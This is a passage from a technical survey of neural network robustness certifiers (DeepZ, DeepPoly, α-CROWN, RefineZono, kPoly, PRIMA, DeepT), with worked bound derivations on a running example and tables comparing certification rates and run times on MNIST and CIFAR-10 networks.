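DeepZ represents x as 2e1 and encloses the ReLU in the band e1 + 0.5 + 0.5e2. Subtracting x/2 = e1 cancels the first noise symbol and leaves y = 0.5 + 0.5e2, which gives the exact range [0, 1]. DeepPoly uses the same upper line and also gives y ≤ 1. Its lower line replaces ReLU(x) with 0, so y ≥ −x/2, which can be as low as −1. The resulting range, [−1, 1], is twice as wide as the exact one. The other lower line, x, would not help, because it gives y ≥ x/2, which can also be as low as −1.

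With a lower line of slope ½, DeepPoly computes y ≥ x/2 − x/2 = 0, and its range is exact. The area rule cannot single out this slope, because every α between 0 and 1 gives the same area when u = |l|.

Neurons x5 and x6 in the running network have the same input range as this one. The next table gives the lower bounds for three slopes in the two cases.

| Lower slope | Bound on x7 = x5 + x6 | Bound on ReLU(x) − x/2 |
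|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| ½ | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 |

The true minimum is 0 in both cases, but the best slope is 0 for x7 and ½ for the other expression. So neither DeepZ nor DeepPoly is always tighter. The table also shows that no rule based only on a neuron's own range can always choose the best slope, since all the neurons involved have the range [−2, 2]. The best slope also depends on what the later layers do with the neuron's output.

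### α-CROWN: tuning the slopes for the property

Every slope between 0 and 1 is sound, so a certifier can try many and keep the best result. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, do this by gradient ascent. Other researchers now call the method α-CROWN. For a property that requires f(x) ≥ 0 throughout the region X, it looks for

max over α of ( min over x in X of L(x, α) ),

where L(x, α) is the linear lower bound on f that back-substitution produces with slopes α. (The paper prints the outer max as a min, evidently by mistake.) The inner minimum has a closed form, so only the slopes need a search:

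1. Choose starting slopes, for example by CROWN's rule.
2. Compute the range of every neuron and the final lower bound by back-substitution.
3. Compute how the final bound would change with each slope.
4. Move all the slopes a little in the direction that raises the bound, and reset any that leave [0, 1] to the nearer end.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the bound is positive or the allotted steps run out.

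In the example above, the lower bound on y is −|2α − 1|. At DeepPoly's slope, α = 0, the bound is −1 and rises twice as fast as α, so a step to α = 0.5 brings it to its exact value, 0. In the running network, let α be the slope used for both x5 and x6, and α9 the slope used for x9. The lower bound on the margin is then 1 − 2αα9. CROWN sets all three slopes to 1, which gives a bound of −1. Lowering either α or α9 from there raises the bound, which reaches the true minimum of 1 when either is 0.

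Each set of slopes gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time, and a bad step cannot produce a false proof. The search is not guaranteed to find the best slopes, because the final bound depends on them in a complicated way.

The slopes are the same free numbers that Wong and Kolter fixed in their dual problem. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that, for given neuron ranges, the best slopes reach exactly the optimum of the triangle linear program. It also found that even this optimum closes little of the gap between certifiers and attacks.

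α-CROWN can nevertheless beat a linear program in practice. A linear program needs fixed ranges for all hidden neurons before it starts, because treating them as variables would make the problem nonlinear. In α-CROWN, the ranges themselves depend on the slopes of earlier layers. Raising the final bound can therefore narrow the ranges, which shrinks the triangles for the next step. In one example that Xu and colleagues plot, the linear program starts far ahead of the untuned bound, and the tuned bound soon overtakes it. A second linear program built on the tuned ranges is slightly tighter again.

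Each step repeats the whole back-substitution, so T steps take roughly T times as long as DeepPoly, plus the time for the gradients. Xu and colleagues used 100 steps for the first bound on a problem and up to 10 for each later one. They estimate that this is still 10 to 100 times faster than solving a linear program, because it is mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly.

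They measured the gain inside branch and bound, where one proof can require tens of thousands of bounds. The three CIFAR-10 networks had between 3,172 and 6,244 ReLUs, and each property ruled out one particular wrong label. The table gives the average time per property in seconds, with a limit of 3,600 seconds. "Batched" means that the GPU handled hundreds of subproblems at once.

| Problems | Linear programs | Fixed slopes, batched | Tuned slopes, one at a time | Tuned slopes, batched |
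|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base network, easy | 522 | 587 | 94 | 12 |
| Base network, medium | 1,335 | 1,470 | 362 | 42 |
| Base network, hard | 2,875 | 3,014 | 1,384 | 634 |
| Wide network | 3,326 | 3,457 | 737 | 375 |
| Deep network | 2,855 | 2,999 | 287 | 82 |

The second and fourth columns of times are the fairest comparison, since both use the same hardware and batches. Tuning the slopes made the search about 5 to 50 times faster. With fixed slopes, the graphics processor gave no advantage over linear programs, because the bounds were too loose for splitting to make quick progress. α-CROWN was still clearly faster than linear programs on a single processor core, so hardware does not explain its lead. β-CROWN later extended the tuning to the conditions that splitting adds.

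Gradient ascent on the slopes requires software that can differentiate the bound. *Fast and Complete* uses auto_LiRPA, an open-source library that Xu, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) present in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*. LiRPA stands for "linear relaxation based perturbation analysis", the machine-learning term for this family of bounds. Earlier implementations of CROWN assumed a plain stack of layers, but auto_LiRPA automatically derives linear bounds for any network written as a graph of operations, including Transformers and networks with many cross-connections such as DenseNet. Since the bounds are differentiable, users can optimise the network's weights as well as the slopes. The library's developers trained certifiable networks this way on reduced versions of ImageNet, a photograph collection with far more classes than CIFAR-10.

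### Slope optimisation in 2025 and 2026

Tuning the slopes has become a standard option between a single pass of DeepPoly and a complete verifier. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* describes DeepPoly as α-CROWN with no tuning steps and every slope set to 0 or 1. It ranks plain intervals as the fastest and loosest, DeepPoly in the middle, and α-CROWN as the slowest and tightest of the incomplete verifiers. The ranking of α-CROWN is fair among methods that bound one neuron at a time, but too broad if it includes methods that bound several neurons jointly.

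The same paper applies α-CROWN to a network that reconstructs images from a noisy radio signal. The network uses PReLU, a variant of ReLU that multiplies negative inputs by a learned number p instead of replacing them with 0. If p is between 0 and 1, any lower line through the origin with a slope between p and 1 is sound, so the slope can be tuned as before, but over a narrower interval. Using ordinary ReLU would have avoided the new derivation but lowered image quality by about 2 decibels.

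The property limits the reconstruction error for all disturbances within a given range. One disturbance is an unknown rotation of the signal's phase, which affects every transmitted symbol by the same angle. Giving each symbol its own interval loses the information that the angle is shared, as giving each pixel its own interval did for rotated images. Adding the rotation to the network as an extra layer with two inputs lowered the median certified error of the largest model from 0.46 to 0.27. With phase errors of up to 10 degrees, the number of certified cases rose from 19 to 192. In tests with real radios, the worst error was 0.082, below the certified limit of 0.128.

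These results show that tuned bounds can be useful outside image classification, but most of the improvement came from the encoding and from training the network to be less sensitive. The results do not isolate the effect of the slopes.

Gomber, Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *Evolving Abstract Transformers for Gradient-Guided, Adaptable Abstract Interpretation*, use a similar search to analyse ordinary programs. Existing program analysers apply one fixed rule to each instruction. In one of the paper's examples, a program subtracts y from x after the analysis has established that x − y ≤ −1. The new x is therefore at most −1, but the standard library does not use the relation between the variables and gives an upper bound of 9. Gomber and colleagues describe a family of sound results by a few parameters and improve them by gradient steps for as long as the user allows. Their system reached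 the tightest results up to 3.2 times faster than existing methods.

Even untuned back-substitution is too slow for some tasks. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) studies how to reuse parts of one proof in another, and one of its MNIST experiments has 750,000 queries. DeepPoly was about 8 times slower than DeepZ on these, so the evaluation uses only DeepZ and boxes.

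## RefineZono, kPoly and PRIMA: solvers and joint bounds for several neurons

DeepZ, DeepPoly and α-CROWN compute their bounds with simple arithmetic, so they are fast. An optimisation solver takes much longer but can find tighter bounds for the same network. RefineZono uses a solver to tighten the ranges of selected neurons. kPoly and PRIMA also enclose several ReLUs in one shape, which captures how their inputs depend on each other.

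### How RefineZono corrects the ranges

Singh and colleagues built RefineZono on DeepZ in 2019. After each affine layer except the first, where DeepZ's ranges are already exact, a solver computes the smallest and largest values that selected neurons can take.

In early layers RefineZono uses MILP, which can describe the network exactly. A ReLU y = ReLU(x) with x in [l, u] becomes four inequalities with an extra variable z that is either 0 or 1:

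y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ uz, y ≤ x − l(1 − z).

The inequalities force y = x if z = 1 and y = 0 if z = 0. In the worst case, the solver has to try both values for every unstable neuron, so MILP becomes too slow in deeper layers. RefineZono then switches to LP, which allows z to be any number from 0 to 1. The last two inequalities now only keep y below the chord, which gives the triangle relaxation.

A narrower range gives DeepZ a smaller band. If the solver shrinks [l, u] to [l′, u′], the slope becomes u′/(u′ − l′) and the band's area falls from u · |l| to u′ · |l′|. If the new range contains no negative values or no positive values, the neuron is stable and needs no band.

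Singh and colleagues show the effect on the earlier network with two hidden layers, where DeepZ's proof fails. DeepZ gives one neuron in the second layer the range [−1.5, 1], which MILP narrows to [−1, 1]. The band's slope rises from 0.4 to 0.5, and its area falls from 1.5 to 1. LP then gives a lower bound of 3.25 on the first score and an upper bound of 3 on the second, which proves the property. With DeepZ alone, these bounds are 1.65 and 3.6.

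On the running network, DeepZ computes the range [−1, 3] for x7, while MILP finds the true range, [0, 2], so the ReLU after it is stable and x9 = x7. The affine form for x7 can still fall to −1, because narrowing the range doesn't change the form. RefineZono therefore stores an interval beside each form. With the interval as a constraint, the margin x9 + 1 lies in [1, 3], its true range.

### Which neurons RefineZono refines

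Solving two problems for every neuron would take too long, so RefineZono ranks the neurons in each layer. It leaves out those that are never positive, because their output is 0 whatever their exact range. It ranks the others once by the width of their range and once by the sum of the absolute values of their outgoing weights, then adds the two ranks. Wide ranges leave more room for tightening, and large weights pass more of the error on to later layers.

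The highest-ranked neurons get the full time limit, which was one second per problem on the undefended fully connected MNIST networks. The next group gets half the average time that the solver needed for the first. A solver that runs out of time still returns the best bound it has proved, so the result is valid even if it isn't exact. (This assumes that rounding inside the solver causes no errors.)

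To test the ranking, Singh and colleagues reversed it on a 9×200 MNIST network, so that the solver's effort was greatest for the neurons ranked least important. The running time hardly changed, and RefineZono certified two fewer images. A difference of two among about 100 test images is only weak evidence that the ranking matters.

In convolutional networks, RefineZono refines only the fully connected layers near the end, because the convolutional layers contain too many candidates. It allows more time for these fully connected layers, 10 or 15 seconds per problem.

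### What RefineZono proved

RefineZono can be complete on small networks. If DeepZ fails to prove a property, RefineZono encodes the whole question as a MILP problem, using DeepZ's ranges for l and u. Singh and colleagues tested it on an aircraft collision avoidance network with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. They divided the input region into 6,300 parts and, in 227 seconds, proved a property known to be hard. This was more than four times faster than the fastest earlier verifier.

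On a 3×50 MNIST network, every complete method proved 85% of the images robust at ε = 0.03, so the way of finding the initial ranges affected only the time. MILP took 123 seconds per image with box ranges and 35 seconds with LP ranges, compared with 28 seconds for RefineZono. DeepZ's ranges are much tighter than boxes and faster to compute than LP ranges.

Complete verification was impractical on the larger networks. The evaluation used the first 100 test images. The table gives the share of correctly classified images that each certifier proved robust and the average time per image.

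| Images | Network | Training | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly | RefineZono |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5×100 | DiffAI | 0.07 | 38% (0.6 s) | 53% (0.3 s) | 53% (381 s) |
| MNIST | 6×100 | undefended | 0.02 | 31% (0.6 s) | 47% (0.2 s) | 67% (194 s) |
| MNIST | 9×100 | undefended | 0.02 | 28% (1.0 s) | 44% (0.3 s) | 59% (246 s) |
| MNIST | 6×200 | undefended | 0.015 | 13% (1.8 s) | 32% (0.5 s) | 39% (567 s) |
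| MNIST | 9×200 | undefended | 0.015 | 12% (3.7 s) | 30% (0.9 s) | 38% (826 s) |
| MNIST | ConvSmall | undefended | 0.12 | 7% (1.4 s) | 13% (6 s) | 21% (748 s) |
| MNIST | ConvBig | DiffAI | 0.2 | 79% (7 s) | 78% (61 s) | 80% (193 s) |
| MNIST | ConvSuper | DiffAI | 0.1 | 97% (133 s) | 97% (400 s) | 97% (665 s) |
| CIFAR-10 | 6×100 | undefended | 0.0012 | 31% (4 s) | 46% (0.6 s) | 46% (765 s) |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvSmall | DiffAI | 0.03 | 17% (6 s) | 21% (20 s) | 21% (550 s) |

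RefineZono's proof rate is 7 to 20 percentage points higher than DeepPoly's on the undefended MNIST networks, but on the fully connected ones it takes roughly a thousand times as long. On the networks trained with DiffAI, the solver adds almost nothing to what DeepPoly proves. Fewer neurons need refining in these networks, so RefineZono takes only about a quarter as long on ConvBig as on the MNIST ConvSmall, even though ConvBig has almost ten times as many neurons.

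RefinePoly applies the same refinement to DeepPoly, whose chord and choice of lower bound both depend on the neuron's range. It starts from tighter bounds than RefineZono, so the solver has less to correct.

### The convex relaxation barrier

LP refinement is limited because it still treats each activation separately. In 2019, Salman and colleagues studied this limit for all methods that bound a neuron's output from below by a convex function of its input and from above by a concave one. DeepZ, Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly all enclose ReLU more loosely than the triangle relaxation does, so none of them can give tighter bounds than a linear program with triangles at every neuron.

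Some verifiers use a dual of the exact problem, without first replacing the ReLUs by triangles. Salman and colleagues proved that, for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and several other functions, the best bound from this dual equals the best bound from the tightest single-neuron relaxation. They call this common limit the convex relaxation barrier.

Salman and colleagues then measured the gap between the barrier and the true robustness of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks of several sizes, some trained normally and others for robustness. Finding the tightest relaxation also requires solving linear programs for the ranges of hidden neurons, and the experiments took more than 22 years of processor time. They compared the results with Wong and Kolter's faster bound, with PGD attacks and, where possible, with exact MILP answers.

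The linear programs certified only slightly larger values of ε than Wong and Kolter's method. The smallest perturbation that PGD needed to cause a misclassification was consistently 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified one. Salman and colleagues also estimated how many images an attacker could get misclassified. Here too, solving the relaxation exactly didn't significantly close the gap to PGD or to the MILP answers, so weak attacks don't explain the whole gap.

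α-CROWN doesn't break this barrier, even though it can beat a linear program that uses fixed ranges. If linear programs also compute all the hidden ranges, layer by layer, no choice of slopes can give a tighter result. Getting past the barrier requires more information about how a neuron's input depends on other neurons, or splitting the problem into cases.

### The missing dependency on the running network

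The barrier appears in the running example network, where x7 = x5 + x6 has a true maximum of 2. A linear program with triangle relaxations gives an upper bound of 3, the same as DeepPoly. Both use the same chords as upper bounds, and the linear program's extra lower bounds don't limit the maximum.

The linear program reaches 3 at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where x3 and x4 are both 1 but the triangles allow each output to be 1.5. This is the height of the chord, which joins the outputs at the two ends of the range. Averaging three parts x3 = 2 (output 2) with one part x3 = −2 (output 0) gives an input of 1 and an output of 1.5. The same holds for x4. But x3 and x4 can't both be at the ends of their ranges, because x4 is always 0 when x3 is 2 or −2.

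Roth (2021), in *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification*, describes the general problem with single-neuron methods, which track dependencies between layers but bound each neuron within a layer separately, under its own worst-case perturbation.

Bounding x5 and x6 jointly removes the error. The pair (x3, x4) always lies in the diamond |x3| + |x4| ≤ 2. For any number x, 2 · ReLU(x) − x = |x|, so the diamond gives the joint constraint

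2x5 + 2x6 − x3 − x4 ≤ 2.

Therefore x7 = x5 + x6 ≤ 1 + x1 ≤ 2, which is the true maximum. The range of the final margin shrinks from [1, 4] to [1, 3], which is also the true range.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) gets past the barrier another way. It bounds one ReLU at a time, but in terms of the separate variables that feed it instead of their weighted sum. In the running network, x5 = ReLU(x1 + x2) with both inputs in [−1, 1]. Since x1 is at most 1, x5 ≤ 1 + x2, and likewise x5 ≤ 1 + x1. The triangle's chord, 0.5(x1 + x2) + 1, is the average of these two bounds. Similarly, x6 = ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the bounds on x5 and x6 gives x7 ≤ (1 + x2) + (1 − x2) = 2, again the true maximum.

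A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many such bounds, so a verifier adds them only as needed. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers, OptC2V, which uses linear programming, and FastC2V, which is faster and uses propagation. In their experiments, FastC2V proved more than the best method limited by the barrier.

### kPoly: the convex hull of several ReLUs

Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, introduced joint constraints like the one for x5 and x6. Their verifier, kPoly, combines them with DeepPoly. It processes a layer with unstable ReLUs as follows:

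1. Sort the neurons by the area of their triangle relaxations and divide them into groups of k, so that neurons with large triangles are together.
2. For each group, use DeepPoly to bound every sum a1x1 + … + akxk in which each a is −1, 0 or 1. This gives 3^k − 1 inequalities on the group's inputs, 8 for a pair and 26 for a group of three.
3. Cut the resulting input shape into up to 2^k pieces, one for each combination of positive and negative inputs. Every ReLU is linear within a piece, so its output is known exactly.
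4. Compute the convex hull of all the pieces, the smallest convex shape that contains them. The shape has 2k dimensions, one for each input and output in the group.

For x3 and x4, step 2 gives exactly the diamond, and step 4 gives the joint constraint. A linear program then combines the constraints from all groups with DeepPoly's bounds. On some networks, kPoly first uses this program to narrow the ranges of hidden neurons. On all networks, it uses the program to check the final property.

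The number of pieces doubles with each extra neuron, and the time to compute an exact hull can grow exponentially with its dimension, so kPoly computes exact hulls only for groups of two or three neurons. For a group of five, it computes the hull of each of the 10 possible triples and uses all their constraints together. This is looser than the true five-neuron hull but tighter than using a single triple.

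Singh and colleagues measured how much the output ranges shrink on a 9×200 MNIST network at ε = 0.015. The ten output ranges form a box whose volume was 4.5 × 10^14 with triangles, 5.1 × 10^7 with pairs and 3.0 × 10^5 with groups of three. Volumes in ten dimensions exaggerate the difference. The typical width of one range, taken as the tenth root of the volume, fell from about 29 with triangles to 5.9 with pairs and 3.5 with groups of three, so most of the gain comes from pairs.

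The kPoly paper also tested joint constraints separately from range refinement, on the first 100 regions for the MNIST ConvSmall network. The linear program proved 20 of them with triangles and 35 with joint constraints. With random groups instead of groups sorted by area, kPoly still proved 34, so grouping neurons helped much more than choosing which ones to group.

kPoly's main groups don't overlap, so it misses most of the dependencies in a layer. A layer with 200 unstable neurons contains 19,900 pairs, but dividing it into separate groups of three puts only about 200 of those pairs in the same group.

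### PRIMA: many overlapping groups

*PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2022) lets the groups overlap. It usually takes sets of up to 100 neurons and forms many groups of three within each set, with any two groups sharing at most one neuron. Using so many groups is practical only if each hull is fast to compute, so PRIMA approximates the hulls.

It starts from the same kind of input shape as kPoly and cuts it into pieces in the same way. But kPoly adds all the outputs at once and computes one hull in 2k dimensions, while PRIMA adds one output at a time and joins the pieces as it goes. For the diamond of x3 and x4, this works as follows:

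1. Cut the diamond into four pieces by the signs of x3 and x4.
2. Add x6 to each piece, as x6 = x4 where x4 is positive and x6 = 0 where it is negative.
3. Join the two pieces with x3 ≥ 0. Their hull is three-dimensional and satisfies x3 − x4 + 2x6 ≤ 2. Joining the two pieces with x3 ≤ 0 gives −x3 − x4 + 2x6 ≤ 2.
4. Add x5, which equals x3 in the first of these hulls and 0 in the second.
5. Join the two hulls, which gives 2x5 + 2x6 − x3 − x4 ≤ 2.

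This gives the same joint constraint as before, but every join except the last is in three dimensions instead of four. The early joins save more dimensions when the group is larger.

To join two shapes, PRIMA uses a standard duality that gives each shape a dual with faces and corners swapped. The hull of two shapes corresponds to the intersection of their duals. An exact method adds the faces of one dual to the other one by one and recomputes all the corners each time, so the number of corners can grow exponentially. PRIMA adds all the faces in one step. It finds new corners where the lines between corners inside and outside the intersection first cross a new face. It then repeats this with the two duals swapped and combines the results.

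This search can miss corners of the intersection. Each missing corner in the dual leaves the hull with one face too few, which makes it larger but still sound. Müller and colleagues prove that the method is exact for shapes of up to three dimensions and runs in time polynomial in the number of corners and faces.

The approximation loses little tightness. For one MNIST image, Müller and colleagues compared about 360 groups of three neurons. The approximate hulls had about 5% more volume than the exact ones, while triangles had four times the volume. PRIMA computed its hulls about 200 times faster and used 44 constraints per group on average instead of 156. Fewer constraints also made the final linear program eight times faster to solve.

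Having enough groups matters more to PRIMA than exactly which groups it uses. On a CIFAR-10 network, random groups improved the bounds about 10% less than the same number of PRIMA's groups, and making up the difference took about twice as many random groups.

### Results against DeepPoly on ReLU networks

The kPoly and PRIMA experiments use the first 1,000 test images, excluding those the network misclassifies. The table gives the number of images each verifier proved robust and the average time per image. The last column counts the correctly classified images for which Müller and colleagues found no adversarial example, which is an upper limit on the number any verifier could prove robust.

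| Images | Network | ε | Classified correctly | DeepPoly | kPoly | PRIMA | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6×100 | 0.026 | 960 | 160 (0.3 s) | 441 (307 s) | 510 (159 s) | 842 |
| MNIST | 9×100 | 0.026 | 947 | 182 (0.4 s) | 369 (171 s) | 428 (301 s) | 820 |
| MNIST | 6×200 | 0.015 | 972 | 292 (0.5 s) | 574 (187 s) | 690 (224 s) | 901 |
| MNIST | 9×200 | 0.015 | 950 | 259 (0.9 s) | 506 (464 s) | 612 (395 s) | 911 |
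| MNIST | ConvSmall | 0.12 | 980 | 158 (3 s) | 347 (477 s) | 640 (51 s) | 733 |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 0.3 | 929 | 711 (21 s) | 736 (40 s) | 775 (5.5 s) | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvSmall | 2/255 | 630 | 359 (4 s) | 399 (86 s) | 458 (16 s) | 481 |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvBig | 2/255 | 631 | 421 (43 s) | 459 (346 s) | 482 (128 s) | 550 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 8/255 | 290 | 243 (12 s) | 245 (91 s) | 248 (1.9 s) | 248 |

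On the five undefended networks (the first five rows), kPoly and PRIMA both at least roughly double DeepPoly's score. On the 6×100 network, verified robustness is 17% with DeepPoly, 46% with kPoly and 53% with PRIMA. The gains are much smaller on the other four networks, which had defensive training. On the ResNet, which was trained with Wong and Kolter's kind of bound, DeepPoly already proves robustness for all but five of the images that could be robust.

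The PRIMA times aren't directly comparable with the others, because the DeepPoly and kPoly figures come from the 2019 experiments on different machines and PRIMA used a graphics processor for convolutional networks. This is why PRIMA appears faster than DeepPoly on ConvBig and the ResNet, even though it runs a DeepPoly analysis first. The MNIST ConvBig must be a different trained network from the one in the DeepPoly paper, where DeepPoly proved only 43% at the same ε.

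Joint constraints are only one reason for the higher scores on fully connected networks. Both verifiers also refine hidden ranges there and use exact MILP for one early layer. Müller and colleagues separated these effects on the first 100 images for the 6×100 network, which they call 5×100 because it has five hidden layers:

| Method | Images proved | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Triangles | 21 | 3 s |
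| Joint constraints | 28 | 17 s |
| Triangles, with LP-refined ranges | 27 | 24 s |
| Joint constraints, with LP-refined ranges | 45 | 99 s |
| As above, with MILP for the second layer's ranges | 54 | 115 s |
| As above, with MILP for the last two layers | 60 | 189 s |

Joint constraints and range refinement each certify only 6 or 7 more images when used alone, but 24 more when used together. Narrower ranges shrink the input region used to compute the joint constraints, and the joint constraints help the solver compute tighter ranges for the next layer.

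In the kPoly experiments, RefineZono proved robustness for 312 images on the 6×100 network, while kPoly did so for 441 in about the same time. On the MNIST ConvBig network, RefineZono proved 648, fewer than DeepPoly's 711, because it starts from DeepZ's looser bounds.

PRIMA also certified more images than OptC2V on all seven networks for which OptC2V's results were available. Its lead was 4 images on the MNIST ConvBig network and 204 on the MNIST ConvSmall network. Müller and colleagues attribute PRIMA's advantage partly to OptC2V's coarse description of the inputs. OptC2V encloses the previous layer's outputs in a box, so it captures dependencies across only one affine layer at a time.

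PRIMA and β-CROWN, which combines branch and bound with tuned slopes, are more closely matched. Müller and colleagues compared them on two CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 images for each network and ε = 2/255. On the smaller network, PRIMA certified 57 images at 53 seconds per image, and β-CROWN certified 43 at 209 seconds. On the larger one, β-CROWN was slightly ahead, with 46 images at 234 seconds per image against PRIMA's 43 at 260 seconds. β-CROWN runs entirely on a GPU, while PRIMA solves its linear programs on a CPU, which takes up most of its time on large networks.

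### Sigmoid, tanh and a steering network

kPoly works only for ReLU, but PRIMA also handles sigmoid, tanh and max pooling. For sigmoid and tanh, it cuts each neuron's range at one point and uses DeepPoly's linear bounds on both sides. It then joins the pieces as before. Each piece is now an approximation, because the functions are curved.

Splitting the input range tightens the bounds even for a single neuron. For the sigmoid on [−2, 2], a split at 0 lets PRIMA use the chord as one of the two bounds on each side, which reduces the area between the bounds from DeepPoly's 1.37 to 0.68. The joint constraints then capture dependencies between neurons. Computing the exact hull for a group of three such neurons can take minutes, while PRIMA takes about 10 milliseconds.

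Müller and colleagues tested undefended MNIST networks on 100 images, and the networks classified 97 to 99 of them correctly. They chose ε so that DeepPoly would prove robustness for fewer than half.

| Activation | Network | ε | DeepPoly proved | PRIMA proved | PRIMA time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 6×100 | 0.006 | 38 | 61 | 73 s |
| tanh | 9×100 | 0.006 | 18 | 52 | 186 s |
| tanh | 6×200 | 0.002 | 39 | 68 | 170 s |
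| tanh | ConvSmall | 0.005 | 16 | 30 | 28 s |
| sigmoid | 6×100 | 0.015 | 30 | 53 | 97 s |
| sigmoid | 9×100 | 0.015 | 38 | 56 | 336 s |
| sigmoid | 6×200 | 0.012 | 43 | 73 | 267 s |
| sigmoid | ConvSmall | 0.014 | 30 | 51 | 47 s |

DeepPoly took at most one second per image. The gains of 14 to 34 images are large, but DeepPoly is a fairly weak baseline here. In the sigmoid example above, CROWN's tangent lines enclose an area of only about 0.22, less than PRIMA's two pieces do. Müller and colleagues describe CROWN as similarly tight to DeepPoly on these functions but didn't run it, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain could also have come from better lines for single neurons.

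They also analysed a self-driving network with about 107,000 neurons that predicts a steering angle from a camera image. The goal here is to bound the prediction error rather than prove that a label stays the same. The network's average error was 7.37 degrees on unaltered images and 11.46 degrees under attack at ε = 2/255. A GPU version of DeepPoly certified an average error of at most 18.35 degrees in 2.4 seconds per image. PRIMA took 240 seconds per image and lowered this bound to 17.05 degrees, closing about a fifth of the gap between the bound and the error under attack.

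### What joint bounds can and cannot capture

Singh and colleagues proved that joint constraints improve on triangles whenever a group's input shape excludes part of the box formed by the individual ranges. The diamond in the running network, for example, excludes the corner where x3 and x4 are both 2. If the shape is the full box, the verifier has no constraint linking the inputs, so grouping the neurons does not improve on the triangles.

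Grouping also can't help when there is only one unstable ReLU. The larger of two inputs p and q is max(p, q) = q + ReLU(p − q). If both range over [0, 1], the true maximum is 1, but the triangle relaxation gives

q + 0.5(p − q) + 0.5 = 0.5(p + q) + 0.5 ≤ 1.5.

PRIMA groups only unstable ReLUs, so it cannot form a group here. The bounds of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues help because they relate the ReLU's output directly to q. Since p is at most 1, ReLU(p − q) ≤ 1 − q, which gives the exact maximum of 1. But PRIMA can use dependencies that go back more than one layer, so the two approaches complement each other.

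Even putting all neurons of a layer into one group doesn't always give exact bounds. For a network with one hidden layer it does, because a linear function always reaches its maximum over a convex hull at a real point of the network. With two hidden layers this can fail. Take an input x in [−1, 1] and let

a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x).

At least one of a and b is always 0, so the smaller of the two is always 0. A second layer can compute this minimum as a − ReLU(a − b). The first layer can output (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the exact convex hull of its outputs also contains their midpoint, (½, ½). There, the second layer computes ½. A verifier that passes a convex set from layer to layer therefore can't prove that the output is below ½, however tightly it encloses each layer.

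A convex hull of the whole network would avoid this error, but *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* points out that computing it is no easier than solving the verification problem. Splitting the input region at x = 0 also avoids it here, because (a, b) then stays on a single line segment in each half. Branch and bound can therefore prove properties that layer-by-layer convex bounds cannot. The later verifier MN-BaB combines branch and bound with joint constraints like PRIMA's.

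## Bounds for other activation functions, derived by hand and by machine

The certifiers described so far handle ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and max pooling, but many networks use other operations, and a certifier needs a sound rule for every operation in the network. Existing rules rarely carry over, because whether a line stays above or below a curve depends on where the curve bends. For example, GELU multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. It looks like a smoothed ReLU, but it dips to about −0.17 near x = −0.75 before it rises. A rule that computes the output range from only the two ends of the input interval would miss the dip and could make the certifier prove something false.

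Operations on two variables are harder to bound, because the bounds are planes over a rectangle of inputs and a plane generally can't match the function at all four corners. A plane's height at the centre is the average of its heights at any two opposite corners. The product xy, with both inputs in [−1, 1], equals 1 at both ends of one diagonal and −1 at both ends of the other. Any upper plane must therefore be at least 1 at the centre and any lower plane at most −1, although the product there is 0. As a result, no pair of planes encloses less volume than the box with constant bounds −1 and 1.

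### DeepT: zonotopes for Transformer networks

Transformer networks, which process text, contain many such products. (They are unrelated to abstract transformers, which this section calls rules.) A Transformer updates each word's vector with a weighted average of vectors from the whole sentence. It computes the weights by taking dot products between vectors and then applying softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepT to certify these networks.

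DeepT first extends the zonotope to other input norms. It writes each variable as

x = c + Σ a_j φ_j + Σ b_j e_j,

where the e_j are ordinary noise symbols and the φ_j share one limit, ‖φ‖_p ≤ 1. The range of x is c ± (‖a‖_q + Σ |b_j|), with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The gain can be large. If 100 coordinates lie in a Euclidean ball of radius 1, their sum is at most 10, while a classical zonotope has to start from the box around the ball and allows 100.

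DeepT handles affine layers exactly. When it multiplies two affine forms, the only nonlinear terms in the result are products of two noise symbols. DeepT encloses the sum of these terms in an interval, which it represents by one new noise symbol. For example, if x = 1 + e1 and y = 1 − e1, then xy = 1 − e1². A fast version of DeepT uses only the fact that e1² has size at most 1, and gets the range [0, 2]. A slower version also uses the fact that a square is never negative, and gets the exact range [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic on x and y gives the wider range [0, 4].

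For softmax, DeepT rewrites the formula before bounding it:

e^(v_i) / Σ_j e^(v_j) = 1 / Σ_j e^(v_j − v_i).

Noise symbols that two scores share now cancel in the difference. If v_1 = e1 and v_2 = e1 + 1, the first output is exactly 1/(1 + e), about 0.27. Interval arithmetic on the original formula would give a range of 0.04 to 1.99. DeepT then needs bands only for the exponential and for 1/x, and it keeps the exponential's band above zero to avoid dividing by zero. It also tightens the bounds on the outputs by using the fact that they sum to 1, and removes some noise symbols between layers to keep their number manageable.

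Bonaert and colleagues report that DeepT, on networks that classify the sentiment of sentences, certifies average radii up to 28 times as large as those of the best earlier verifier, which was based on CROWN. That factor depends as much on how loose the earlier bounds were as on DeepT, and it doesn't measure how close DeepT comes to the true radii.

### Recurrent networks: a sigmoid times a tanh

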